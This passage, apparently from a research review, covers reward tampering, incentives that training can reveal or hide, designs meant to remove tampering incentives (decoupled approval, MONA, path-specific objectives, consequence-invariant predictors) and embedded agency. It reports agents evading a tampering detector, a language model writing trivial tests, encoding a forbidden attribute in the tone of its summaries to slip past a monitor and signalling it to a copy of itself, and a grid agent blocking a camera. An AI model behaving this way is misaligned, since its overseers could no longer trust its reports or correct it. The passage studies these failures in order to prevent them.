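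The video game example shows that a capable agent needs to understand where reward comes from, but not that it would want reward regardless of its source. A player can use the score to learn how a game works and still have no interest in points gained by cheating. Such a player behaves like a true reward optimizer until cheating becomes possible, so we can't tell from good performance on ordinary tasks which of the two training has produced.

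Turner's claim is also narrower than his title suggests. In a note added in 2023, he restricted the essay to model-free policy gradient methods, such as REINFORCE and PPO, which adjust a policy directly without using a model of the environment to plan. An agent that predicts the reward of each plan and carries out the best one does seek reward, because its designers built it to. *Two notions of a goal*, a reply to Turner's essay, distinguishes agents whose training stops before deployment from agents that keep learning. The former only act on what they have already learned. When an agent keeps learning, reward continues to shape its policy while it acts, so a single successful act of tampering in deployment could reinforce itself.

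Turner's objection doesn't deny that tampering would bring more reward. It concerns whether training leads a learner to discover this and act on it.

### Incentives that training hides

Krueger and colleagues use separate terms for these questions. An incentive is *present* if the behaviour would improve performance. It is *revealed* if a learner with enough capacity and experience would learn the behaviour more often than by chance, and *hidden* otherwise. It is *pursued* if the learner behaves that way. For example, a supervised model would score better if it memorised the test questions, but developers hide this incentive by keeping the test set out of training. A learner may fail to pursue a revealed incentive because the behaviour is too hard to learn.

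In a complicated system, it is hard to tell whether an incentive is hidden from the learner or the learner is too weak to pursue it. Krueger and colleagues therefore built two "unit tests" simple enough that any learner should pursue the incentive if it is revealed. A learner passes if it does not pursue the incentive.

In the supervised test, the learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers that both average zero, and its loss is the squared error. The best prediction for each number is 0. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other will be exactly 0 in the next round. If both normally have a variance of 1, always predicting 0 gives an average loss of 2 per round. Predicting just over 0.5 adds 0.25 to the current round's loss and reduces the next round's loss by 1, for an average of about 1.25. Ordinary training doesn't find this strategy because each update depends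 only on the error in the current round.

The reinforcement learning test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous action. Cooperating lowers the current reward by half a point and raises the next round's reward by a full point. An agent that always cooperates earns 0 per round, while one that always defects earns −0.5. Krueger and colleagues set the agent to maximise only its current reward, so it should defect. Cooperation counts as a failure because the agent is giving up current reward to change its own future environment.

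Learners trained in the ordinary way almost always passed both tests. The researchers then added *population-based training*, which trains many learners in parallel. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best-performing fifth and randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. Learners in large populations often failed both tests, although the loss and the rewards were the same as before. Shorter intervals between replacements also led to more failures.

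Selection can reveal the incentive by comparing learners over a longer period than any single update covers. Krueger and colleagues replaced population-based training with an outer algorithm that maximised total reward over a period of one or more steps. This also produced cooperation, but only when the period was longer than one step.

Population-based training sometimes failed even when it selected after every step, probably because a learner's present behaviour is correlated with its past behaviour. Suppose five learners all cooperate until one switches to defecting. In that round the defector earns 0.5 and the others earn 0, so selection replaces another learner with a copy of the defector. In the next round the copy earns 0.5, because the learner it replaced had cooperated. But the original defector earns −0.5 because it defected in the previous round, so it is replaced next. If nothing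 else changes the learners, all five will be cooperating again within a few rounds.

Such correlations can cause failures without any selection among learners. Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action, also cooperated most of the time in 10 of 30 runs, even though it was set to maximize only the current reward. This happened only when the researchers chose starting conditions that made cooperation possible; otherwise the algorithm always learned to defect. Still, the result shows that setting a learner to maximize only the current reward does not guarantee that it will behave as if it ignores future rewards.

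### A simulated news recommender

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. The recommender predicted which article a visitor would click on and put one at the top of the page. Showing an article always increased that user type's interest in similar ones. Users who liked what they saw became more likely to return.

Population-based training, which selected recommenders for accuracy, made them accurate sooner. It also changed the mix of users and their interests faster, and changed the interests more overall. The site usually ended up with a single type of user after a few hundred steps.

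A recommender that learns faster might change its users more simply because it is better at its job, so the researchers compared recommenders at the same level of accuracy. Those from population-based training had changed their users more than the others had when accuracy was above 60%, and less when it was below. This suggests that only fairly strong recommenders could exploit the incentive. The simulation assumes that recommendations change people, so it is not evidence about how much real recommenders do so. The results also depended on starting with a roughly even mix of users, and on that mix changing faster than individual interests.

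Krueger and colleagues proposed *context swapping*, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment after every step. A learner that cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma still loses half a point, but the next learner in that copy gets the benefit, so selection no longer favours cooperators. In both unit tests, context swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour almost to the level of ordinary training, although learners in small populations with very frequent selection still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

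Context swapping did not work for the news recommender. With population-based training, it had no significant effect on how much the users changed. Without population-based training, it mainly made learning harder. Context swapping depends on the copies of the site staying similar. They start with the same users, but a system that strongly changes its users makes the copies diverge, so what a recommender learns on one may be wrong for the next.

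### When developers do the selecting

Selection can reveal an incentive that stays hidden in each individual training run, as with the coin forecaster from the section on retraining. Retraining leads to the stable forecast of 75%. Suppose a developer deploys several slightly different forecasters, each with its own coin, and keeps the one with the lowest error. Repeating this would move the forecast towards the optimal 83%, even though training never rewarded any forecaster for influencing its coin.

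Companies make similar comparisons when they test several versions of a product on separate groups of users and keep the version with the best results. If each group stays with one version for months, a version that makes its users more predictable, or drives away those it serves badly, will have better results because of it. Moving users between versions every day would remove much of that advantage, but it would also hide benefits that take time to appear, such as users learning something.

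## Training designs that remove the incentive

Developers could try to prevent tampering by detecting and penalising it. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues tested this in a simulated 3D world in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020). They trained a neural network to recognise tampering, and it caught every episode in which an existing agent tampered. But a new agent trained against this detector eventually learned to tamper in small steps, and in 46% of its episodes it tampered undetected. Other designs change what training rewards, so that an agent gains nothing by tampering even if nobody notices.

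### Judging the future by the present reward function

An ordinary agent that plans at time k tries to maximise

Σ R(S_t; Θ_t), summed over future times t,

where S_t is the state of the world at time t and Θ_t is the reward function in force at that time. The agent can raise this sum by improving the world or by changing Θ_t. *Current-reward optimisation*, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2007, replaces Θ_t with Θ_k, the reward function at the time of planning. A later change to the reward function then earns nothing in itself.

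The change can still matter to the agent because it affects what the agent will do later. In the grid of rocks and diamonds, the reward function favours rocks until the user corrects it. An agent that foresees the correction avoids the user, because it would stop bringing rocks afterwards. Everitt and colleagues therefore also consider an agent that plans as if it will always pursue its present goal. This agent has no reason to avoid the user, so it crosses the user's square on its way and brings the diamond after the correction.

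The result assumes that rewards depend only on the state of the world, and that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other agents could read the reward function, for example, the agent might rewrite it to convince them that it will cooperate. An agent trained this way also doesn't prepare for corrections it could have predicted or protect its reward function from accidents.

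### Feedback that the agent cannot steer

An agent can plan for corrections safely if its actions can't change what it expects to learn from them. In one version, *direct learning*, the agent treats the intended reward function as an unknown fact and the user's feedback as evidence about it. Tampering with the feedback doesn't change that function, so the agent's only reason to influence the feedback is to make it more informative. In the grid, the agent visits the user as soon as possible if it knows the user's corrections are trustworthy.

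In another version, the agent predicts the reward function the user would have given it if it had followed a fixed, harmless policy, such as walking to the user and staying there. It then maximises that reward, regardless of the feedback it actually receives.

Direct learning requires the designer to specify how feedback relates to what the user wants. The agent can't learn this relationship because it never observes the intended reward. If the designer gets it wrong, the agent may treat a valid correction as noise. The counterfactual version avoids this problem but needs accurate predictions about events that never happened. It may also ignore a real correction that the user would not have made under the harmless policy. Both designs can require a lot of computation. An agent may also seek more information in harmful ways, for example by interrogating the user.

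Neither method stops an agent from feeding its reward function false inputs, like the pictures of diamonds taped to the camera lens. In 2012, Bill Hibbard proposed computing the reward from the agent's beliefs about the world instead of the camera image, a remedy that Everitt and colleagues analyse. An agent that remembers taping up the pictures knows that the goal area is empty. But the reward function then has to interpret the agent's beliefs correctly, and an agent could exploit any beliefs that the function misinterprets.

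### Asking about another action

Uesato and colleagues start from *approval*, a supervisor's score for how good an action is overall, including its later effects. The agent picks the action with the highest expected score. Suppose it can press a button that adds 10 points to any score it receives, and the supervisor gives 1 point for useful work and 0 for pressing it. An ordinary learner receives 1 for working and 10 for pressing, so it learns to press.

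In *decoupled approval*, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy π. It carries out action a and asks the supervisor about action k. If δ(s, k) is the supervisor's score for k in state s, and c is the amount that tampering adds, training changes the policy's parameters in the direction

[δ(s, k) + c] · ∇log π(k | s).

The amount c depends on the action the agent took but not on k, the action it asked about. Because the agent drew the two actions independently, the average contribution of c is the average of c times the average of ∇log π(k | s). The average of ∇log π(k | s) is zero because the probabilities of all actions always add up to 1. On average, training therefore changes the policy exactly as it would without tampering.

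The proof assumes that tampering shifts the scores of all actions equally, so it doesn't cover an agent that persuades its supervisor to favour a particular action. The supervisor also has to know the environment well enough to judge long-term effects.

In the 3D experiment, agents collected apples, and the distance between two movable blocks stored each piece of feedback. An agent could falsify its feedback by pushing or throwing a block.

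| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from the detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval of the action taken, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
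| True rewards that the agent could not alter | 6% | 14.8 |

The last row suggests that about 6% of episodes involve accidental contact with the blocks. Much of the improvement came from approval alone, because an agent that looks only one step ahead doesn't set up chances to tamper. Decoupling removed most of the remaining tampering. The best decoupled agent earned about 7% less than the agent with true rewards, but this is an optimistic estimate of the loss, because the approval scores came from a network trained on the true rewards and a human supervisor would make more mistakes.

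### Leaving one effect out of the score

Sometimes the part of the world that needs protection is a person's opinions or tastes. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, call such a part *delicate* if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate. They use causal influence diagrams to remove the paths that lead from the agent's action through the delicate part Z to the reward. The agent scores each action a by

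U(a, Z_ā),

the total reward that a would bring if Z developed as it would have under a default action ā.

In the earlier example, a recommender's political posts make users more partisan and so more likely to click on such posts. If the recommender scores each post as if users' opinions had not changed, political posts get a 40% click rate from users who are not yet partisan, and apolitical posts get 50%. The recommender therefore shows those users apolitical posts, even though it could reach a 70% click rate by making them partisan.

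The agent may still change Z as a side effect. For example, the recommender would do so if political posts were the most popular with everyone. The design is therefore safe only if Z is *stable*, meaning that actions not aimed at changing it are unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political opinions might be fairly stable because they already withstand many influences, but they have no general way to prove stability.

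The design changed users' interests less than ordinary population-based training did in tests on Krueger and colleagues' simulated news site, where users always become more interested in what they see. Accuracy was about the same, and training took less than 15% longer. But the interests still drifted, and even random recommendations caused some drift. Context swapping, Krueger and colleagues' own remedy, slowed the drift at first but led to more by the end.

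A simulation can calculate how users' interests would have developed under other recommendations. On a real site, experiments alone can't generally show this when effects build up over several steps, so the developer needs a model of the users or a rough substitute for one, such as the assumption that their interests stay fixed.

The same framework covers several of the other designs. Current-reward optimisation, for example, treats the reward function as the delicate part and holds it fixed, while decoupled approval compares the action taken with another action drawn from the same policy. These designs therefore need stability too. Even if the agent gains nothing from damaging the reward function, the function isn't safe if the agent often damages it by accident.

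### Approving each step in advance

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, address plans in which an early step makes a later reward easier to get. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning favours an action for its immediate reward plus all the rewards that follow. MONA instead maximises

r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a),

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The agent can still carry out long plans, but it learns them from the overseer's foresight and not from their results. Farquhar and colleagues prove that the agent then has no incentive to control later states or rewards. It does have an incentive to influence the overseer's approval of the current action.

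Experiments in three environments compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning, using the same rewards for both. In the first, a language model (Gemini 1.5 Flash) wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. An evaluator checked whether the tests were correct but not whether they covered the problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, which made the second step easy. It received more reward than the MONA model, but its programs did worse on a separate set of good tests.

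In the second environment, the same kind of model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from its summary. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to encode nationality in the tone of the summary. It described the same finances more favourably when the applicant was Welsh than when the applicant was English. A monitor that looked for mentions of nationality almost never flagged the summaries. The MONA model did about as well as is possible without using nationality, and its decisions didn't change when the researchers changed the applicant's nationality.

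The third was a grid in which an agent pushed boxes into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it detected the first box going in, so an agent that blocked the camera could score twice. The second box was worth 1 point and each step deducted 0.01, so blocking the camera increased the total reward if it took fewer than 100 extra steps. Agents that optimised over long horizons learned to block the camera, but the MONA agent did not. When the researchers added errors to the overseer's estimates, the agent needed a somewhat longer horizon to solve the task, but there was still a range of horizons at which it solved the task without blocking the camera.

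The approval must not depend on what actually happens next. Farquhar and colleagues tried scoring each loan summary by having a fixed copy of the model make the loan decision and checking the result. The summariser soon learned to signal the applicant's nationality to this copy through the tone of its summaries, even though it was still trained to optimise only one step ahead.

MONA also can't prevent cheating that takes a single step, such as a program that recognises the expected tests and prints stored answers. And it discourages good plans that the overseer can't foresee. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to experts but turned out to be brilliant. Because of this drawback, they didn't recommend MONA for 2025 systems.

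### Training a predictor on fixed data

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, propose a predictor that only estimates probabilities. Separate software does the planning and acting, and uses the estimates to block dangerous actions. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, give the example of an agent planning to install a software patch. The predictor estimates how likely the patch is to fix the flaw, interrupt an essential service or create a new flaw, and the surrounding software compares these estimates with limits set by people.

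The predictor Q learns from a fixed dataset. Most records state that a source made a claim, and only measurements, computations and proofs count as facts. The aim is for the predictor to explain people's claims and goals without adopting them. Training minimises a loss J(Q), which is zero only if Q equals the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that follow from the dataset and a prior chosen beforehand.

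Under *consequence-invariant training*, the loss, the updates and the choice among saved versions of the model must also not reward or penalise a predictor for what its answers cause, or are likely to cause, after deployment. The predictor still learns to forecast the effects of its own answers, but it is not rewarded for causing them. In Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's terms, the design allows learning but excludes steering. Developers may later add the observed outcomes of the answers to a larger dataset for a new training run, as ordinary records.

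Bengio and colleagues also express the requirement as a symmetry. Let σ be any reshuffling of possible futures that leaves the past and the prior probabilities unchanged, such as swapping heads and tails in all future coin tosses. Then J(Q) must equal J(σQ), where σQ is the predictor with its answers reshuffled in the same way. A loss that favoured predictors for bringing about heads would fail this test. The symmetry does not rule out steering towards a target that the reshuffling leaves unchanged. For example, swapping left and right does not rule out a predictor that steers everything towards the middle.

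### Questions with several self-fulfilling answers

The earlier question of whether a company will go bankrupt within a week can have more than one accurate answer. If the published forecast is 10%, investors stay calm and the chance is 10%. If it is 95%, they panic and the chance is 95%. Developers who select systems for low squared error in deployment would favour one that forecasts 95%, because its average squared error is 0.0475 instead of 0.09.

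In Bengio and colleagues' design, the surrounding software looks for an answer q that remains correct after its release:

q = Q(y | x, do(release q)).

Here y is the event, x is the context, and "do" marks an action whose effects the predictor must account for. Both 10% and 95% satisfy the equation, so the software must choose between them by an explicit rule that people can audit, such as releasing the answer with the lowest predicted harm. Choosing this way still steers the outcome, but for a purpose that people have written down. If no answer satisfies the equation, as with the students who get help only when the prediction is below one half, the software can release the answer that comes closest.

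*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier version of the proposal, which avoids the choice by letting the system predict what would happen if it did not exist or had no effect on the world. Such a forecast can't be chosen for its effects, but it may become wrong once people read it.

### The chance of a dangerous predictor

Training never reaches the exact posterior, so Bengio and colleagues also ask how likely it is to stop at a dangerous predictor. A guardrail withholds any answer that the predictor itself expects to raise the odds of a specified harm too much. A predictor is dangerous if its answers, taken together, still raise those odds above a set limit. The theorem groups predictors into bands with similar loss and states that

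chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the predictors are random. C_bad is the largest factor by which training increases that share within a band. The proof multiplies the two limits in each band and averages over the bands. If at most one predictor in a million is dangerous in each band before training, and training multiplies that share by at most 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most 0.1%.

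The argument that R_shell is small depends on *sparsity*. Bengio and colleagues consider harms that require many coordinated mistakes. In their example, a chatbot gradually damages the mental health of 100 users, which requires the predictor to misjudge 100 dangerous replies to each user. If 1% of predictors made any given mistake and the mistakes were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000.

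The theorem doesn't require mistakes to be independent, but this tiny number is only valid if they are, and a single flaw can cause thousands of mistakes. If one random predictor in a million underestimated this harm everywhere, R_shell would be at least one in a million, however many mistakes the harm required. Bengio and colleagues accept that such a systematic error would be dangerous, but they expect it to be rare and see no reason for training to favour it. That is plausible for a loss that ignores consequences, but it is an assumption. Nobody can compute C_bad or R_shell directly in practice, and tests can show that a proposed value is too low but can't confirm it.

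The paper's guarantee doesn't cover other dangers, including honest mistakes due to too little data or computing power, misuse, hostile queries, agents built around the predictor, and interactions between several predictors. The theorem also measures harm by the posterior's own probabilities, so it doesn't cover hazards that the data don't reveal. The paper doesn't settle exactly how the symmetry relates to the plain prohibition. Bengio and colleagues set out requirements for turning text into records but give no complete algorithm, and they report no experiments, so any loss in performance is unmeasured. They argue that the predictor could retain the predictive power of a language model, but their design doesn't start from an existing one.

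### Selection outside the training run

The designs close different channels of influence.

| Design | Influence that no longer pays | Influence that can still pay | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current-reward optimisation, planning as if the goal stays fixed | Changing the future reward function | Falsifying its inputs | No preparation for corrections |
| Uninfluenceable feedback | Steering what the feedback teaches | Falsifying inputs; pressing the user for information | A model of the user, or of events that never happened |
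| Decoupled approval | Shifting all scores equally | Changing the scores of particular actions | A supervisor who can judge long-term effects |
| Path-specific objectives | Changing the part marked as delicate | Changing anything else | Lost reward; a model of what would have happened |
| MONA | Setting up later rewards | Misleading the overseer about the current step | Good plans that the overseer can't foresee |
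| Consequence-invariant training | Changing the world through released predictions | None through the training signal, if developers keep to the rules | No selection by results in deployment |

The main objection to consequence-invariant training is that developers choose, update and replace models between training runs based on their performance in deployment. As with the coin forecasters, this can reward steering that no training run rewarded. A company that keeps whichever predictor has the lowest error in deployment will favour predictors that announce the 95% chance of bankruptcy.

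Bengio and colleagues recognise this danger but say their rules forbid such a choice. Developers may compare saved versions only on the fixed data, and any choice made during deployment must follow explicit, audited criteria. A predictor also gains nothing in its own training run by influencing the data for the next one. The prior and the dataset must also be neutral, so developers can't adjust them to make the next predictor produce outcomes they prefer.

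The reply works if the developer follows the rules, but the guarantee then depends on the company's conduct as well as its algorithm. The company would have to stop choosing predictors by their results with customers, which is a common way to choose products. Even then, customers might move to a competitor whose forecasts come true more often, and auditing one company would not prevent that.

The other designs have the same weakness if they apply only to training updates. In the path-specific test on the news site, Farquhar and colleagues changed the score that decided which recommenders to copy, but not the ordinary updates. A company comparing versions of a product could similarly estimate how each would have scored if its users had not changed, but it would need a reliable estimate of how much each version had changed them.

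## The view that the agent must be modelled as part of its environment

The training designs in the previous section keep the standard assumption that an agent is separate from its environment, and close particular channels between the two. Some researchers expect such fixes to keep failing, because a real agent is a computation that runs inside the environment it models. Other parts of that environment can copy the agent, read its code or predict what it will do, and closing particular channels may not cover all of these interactions.

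### Agents inside their worlds

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) uses two characters to contrast the agents that standard reinforcement learning describes with those that the study of embedded agency is about. The first, Alexei, is playing a video game. He sees only the screen, acts only through the controller, and can hold every possible version of the game in his head. He never has to think about himself, because he isn't in the game. The second, Emmy, is an embedded agent who lives in the world she is trying to change. She is smaller than that world, so she can't hold a complete model of it. She is made of the same parts as everything else, so events can alter her, and there may be copies of her elsewhere.

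Choosing the better of two options is hard even to define for an embedded agent. Suppose a program can take $5 or $10 and knows its own source code. It searches for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take $5 I get x, and if I take $10 I get y". If it finds one in which x is larger than y, it takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10.

The program would take the $5 if it found a proof of the statement "if I take $5 I get $5, and if I take $10 I get $0". Taking the $5 would make the statement true, because in logic an "if" sentence with a false condition counts as true. Löb's theorem states that if one can prove that a proof of a statement would make it true, one can prove the statement. Given enough time, the program therefore finds the proof and takes the $5. Experience can't correct the mistake, because the program never takes the $10.

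### AIXI in a world with another AIXI

The best-known theory of an agent like Alexei is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI considers every program that could be producing its observations and rewards. A program of ℓ bits starts with weight 2^(−ℓ), so a 20-bit program has about a thousandth the weight of a 10-bit one. AIXI discards programs that contradict what it has seen and picks the action with the highest expected total reward under the remaining programs. No computer can run AIXI, but theorists use it as a standard for ideal learning.

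The theorems about how well AIXI acts assume *realisability*, which means that the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses and starts with a positive weight. If that weight is w, the agent's total excess prediction error is at most log₂(1/w) bits, however long the agent runs. For a weight of 2^(−100), the bound is 100 bits.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) explains why these theorems don't apply when the world contains a second AIXI. AIXI's hypotheses are environments whose probabilities a computer can approximate with estimates that only ever rise. AIXI's own behaviour is too complex for that class, so the first AIXI's hypotheses don't include any environment that contains another AIXI.

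Adding the missing policy to the list doesn't solve the problem. Suppose agents A and B each keep a list of policies that the other might follow, and someone adds B's actual policy to A's list. A's beliefs change, so its best policy may change, and the new policy may be missing from B's list. Adding it there can change B's policy, which may then be missing from A's list, and so on. The agents need a list that already contains the best policies of agents who use that list.

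Another repair is to have the agent predict its own actions the same way it predicts everything else. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) study this version, called joint AIXI, in an environment that returns the agent's last action as its reward. For some sequences of actions, the agent never becomes reliably confident of this rule. It treats its own actions as evidence about which program is running the world, so complicated actions can shift weight to the wrong programs. The proof lets an adversary choose the actions, and joint AIXI might never choose such a sequence itself. A standard way of rescaling the probabilities fixes the problem in deterministic environments, but whether it works in random ones is an open question.

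### Newcomb's problem as a learning problem

*Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox* (2020) points out a further restriction in AIXI's framework, which is that the environment may respond to AIXI's past and present actions but not to its policy. An environment that responds to the policy, such as the office where somebody has read the robot's code, is *policy-dependent*.

The standard example is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A transparent box contains $1,000. An opaque box contains $1,000,000 if a predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing if the predictor expected it to take both. The predictor has already decided whether to fill the opaque box, so taking both always brings $1,000 more, yet agents who take only the opaque box end up richer.

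Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, turn this into a learning problem with smaller payoffs. The opaque box holds 10 or nothing, and the transparent box holds 5. If the agent takes only the opaque box with probability p, the predictor fills that box with probability p. The average rewards are

only the opaque box: 10p,

both boxes: 10p + 5,

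the policy as a whole: p·10p + (1 − p)(10p + 5) = 5 + 5p.

A *value-based* learner, such as Q-learning, increasingly chooses the action with the highest estimated value. Here it learns that taking both boxes yields 5 more whatever p is, so p falls to 0 and the learner earns 5, whereas always taking only the opaque box would earn 10.

Bell and colleagues prove that such learners can settle only on *ratifiable* policies, at least in the states they keep visiting. A policy is ratifiable if every action it takes is among the best available when the environment responds to that policy. The proof assumes that the learner ends up choosing only the actions it values most, and that its estimates of those values become accurate for whatever policy it settles on. If the policy sometimes took a worse action, the learner's estimates would eventually reflect this and it would stop choosing that action.

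In a problem with one state, "ratifiable" means the same as "stable" in the earlier sections. Newcomb's problem is therefore another case where the stable policy and the optimal policy differ. The learner fails because it scores actions one at a time. A developer who deployed whole policies with p = 0.4 and p = 0.6 would measure average rewards of 7 and 8, and would move towards taking one box. The earlier method of comparing pairs of slightly different policies also uses the average rewards of whole policies.

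A learner may also never settle on a policy. In the Death in Damascus problem, a traveller can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and Death waits in the city where he expects to find the traveller. Escaping Death earns 10. If the traveller stays with probability q, Death waits in Damascus with probability q, so staying earns 10(1 − q) on average and fleeing earns 10q. The only ratifiable policy is to choose each city with equal probability, which earns 5 on average and is also optimal.

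Suppose a learner takes the action with the higher estimate 99% of the time and the other action 1% of the time. While it mostly stays, staying earns 0.1 and fleeing earns 9.9, so its estimates eventually lead it to mostly flee. The same then happens in reverse. It earns only about 0.2 per round because it is nearly always predictable, and it would earn even less if it took the other action less than 1% of the time.

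Learners whose action probabilities vary smoothly with their estimates can do better. In experiments on a similar problem, they reliably found the ratifiable policy if their randomness decreased slowly enough. But Bell and colleagues construct a problem with three actions in which even these learners can't converge. A ratifiable policy always exists if the environment responds continuously to the policy, so the difficulty is reaching it.

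Self-driving cars show how this could matter in practice. If a car switches at random between careful and aggressive days, other drivers can't tell which to expect, and careful driving may look best. But if such cars then always drive carefully, other drivers may learn this and cut in front of them more often. Bell and colleagues think that most real situations are only partly like Newcomb's problem, since most of a car's surroundings respond to its actions rather than its policy.

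### Planning for the worst case

An agent can become very confident of something false if none of its hypotheses is true. Suppose a coin is fair, but an agent considers only the hypotheses that it lands heads 40% or 60% of the time. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 60% by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. After 1,000 tosses, one side will typically lead by about 30, which puts the odds near 200,000 to 1 in favour of one false hypothesis over the other. The lead will keep switching between heads and tails, so the agent's confidence will swing from one hypothesis to the other forever.

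*Infra-Bayesianism*, which Vanessa Kosoy and a co-author introduced in 2020, lets a hypothesis leave part of the world unspecified. Each hypothesis can be a set of probability distributions, and the agent judges a policy by the least favourable member:

value of a policy = lowest value of λ·E_μ[reward] + b in the set.

Here μ is a distribution over possible histories and λ is its weight. At the start, λ can be 1 and b can be 0, so the value is the lowest expected reward. When an observation rules out some histories, the agent adds to b the value they would have had, which keeps its later choices consistent with its original plan. If the world stays within the limits the set describes, the agent will get at least the calculated value on average, even if the world is hostile or far more complex than the agent.

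Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built the first working version, for problems with a single state. In one test, one arm of a slot machine paid out between 30% and 70% of the time and the other between 40% and 80%, and the exact rates changed in unknown ways. The agent always pulled the second arm, which guaranteed an average payout rate of at least 40%. It would do so even if the first arm had paid more for a long time, because an adversary might be luring it there.

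The agent also took one box in a version of Newcomb's problem whenever the predictor was more than 55% accurate, which is the optimal policy. But its programmers had given it the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing left to learn. They also made it evaluate whole policies. The test therefore supports evaluating whole policies more than it supports planning for the worst case.

A third test included traps. One arm gave a reward 70% of the time and the other 30%, and the agent didn't know which was which. In risky worlds, the arm that rewarded more often also sometimes deducted 1,000 points. The researchers compared the infra-Bayesian agent with ordinary Bayesian agents that started with a fixed belief about how common risky worlds were.

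| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The cautious infra-Bayesian agent avoided most of the losses that came from a badly wrong belief. A Bayesian agent with the right belief did just as well in risky worlds. In mostly safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret was about a hundred times the Bayesian agent's. The infra-Bayesian agent's regret also grows in proportion to time.

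### Agents that predict themselves

Meulemans and colleagues instead make the set of hypotheses large enough to include the agent. Their agent assigns probabilities to whole universes, each a program that produces both the agent's actions and everything else.

They avoid the endless loop of agents A and B by using a *reflective oracle*, which Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano introduced in 2015, and also develop an alternative to it. A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that can themselves consult the oracle. When any definite answer would make itself false, it answers at random. For example, if two players of rock-paper-scissors could predict each other perfectly, no definite prediction would be consistent, but assigning each move a probability of one third would be.

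If the agent gives the true universe a positive weight, its predictions converge to the truth. Several such agents playing together converge to an approximate *subjective embedded equilibrium*, in which each agent does what is best given its beliefs. Those beliefs can include links between its choices and those of other agents.

This makes cooperation possible in a prisoner's dilemma between two similar agents. Suppose each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator gets 0. If an agent believes the other will make the same choice with probability m, it expects 3m from cooperating and m + 5(1 − m) from defecting. Cooperating is better if m is above 5/7, or about 71%. Ordinary game theory treats the other player's choice as fixed and always recommends defecting.

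However, the same kind of reasoning can keep an agent from improving. Suppose it earns 0.5 per step and could earn 1 by changing its behaviour, but believes that if it changes, there is a 90% chance it lives in a universe with no rewards. It expects only 0.1 per step from changing, so it never does, and never learns that its belief is wrong. Meulemans and colleagues prove that, for any deterministic policy and environment, some beliefs make an embedded agent stick to exactly that policy. Convergence to a subjective equilibrium therefore does not guarantee good behaviour. Their agents are also uncomputable and must all share the same oracle.

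### An agent simulated by its environment

*The World Is Bigger!* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) starts instead with an agent that is always too small for its world. One such world is Conway's Game of Life, a grid in which each cell's next state depends only on its own state and those of its eight neighbours. The grid can run any computer program, including an agent. The agent occupies a limited number of cells and has limited memory, so there are always some behaviours it can't produce.

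The paper also proves that an agent of this kind is suboptimal if it stops learning. Researchers who study retraining would count it as a success if a model stopped changing, but here it is a failure. The result depends on the agent's objective, which Lewandowski and colleagues call *interactivity*:

K(future behaviour) − K(future behaviour, given past behaviour),

where K is the length of the shortest program that produces the behaviour. The agent scores well if its future is complex but predictable from its past. In practice, the researchers estimate this by how much continued learning reduces the agent's prediction errors, which is zero if it stops learning. The theorem therefore doesn't show that an agent with an ordinary reward has to keep learning.

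In a small experiment, agents observed only their own actions. Deep linear networks kept their interactivity high, but networks with the nonlinear units common in modern AI did not.

### Mistakes that cannot be undone

Even if one of an agent's hypotheses is true, the agent has to experiment to find out which, and some experiments do permanent damage. In *Asymptotic Learnability of Reinforcement Problems with Arbitrary Dependence*, Ryabko and Hutter (2006) asked which environments let an agent recover from its mistakes well enough to learn. *On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence* (2008) gives their fuller answer, which covers environments that respond to the whole history of actions.

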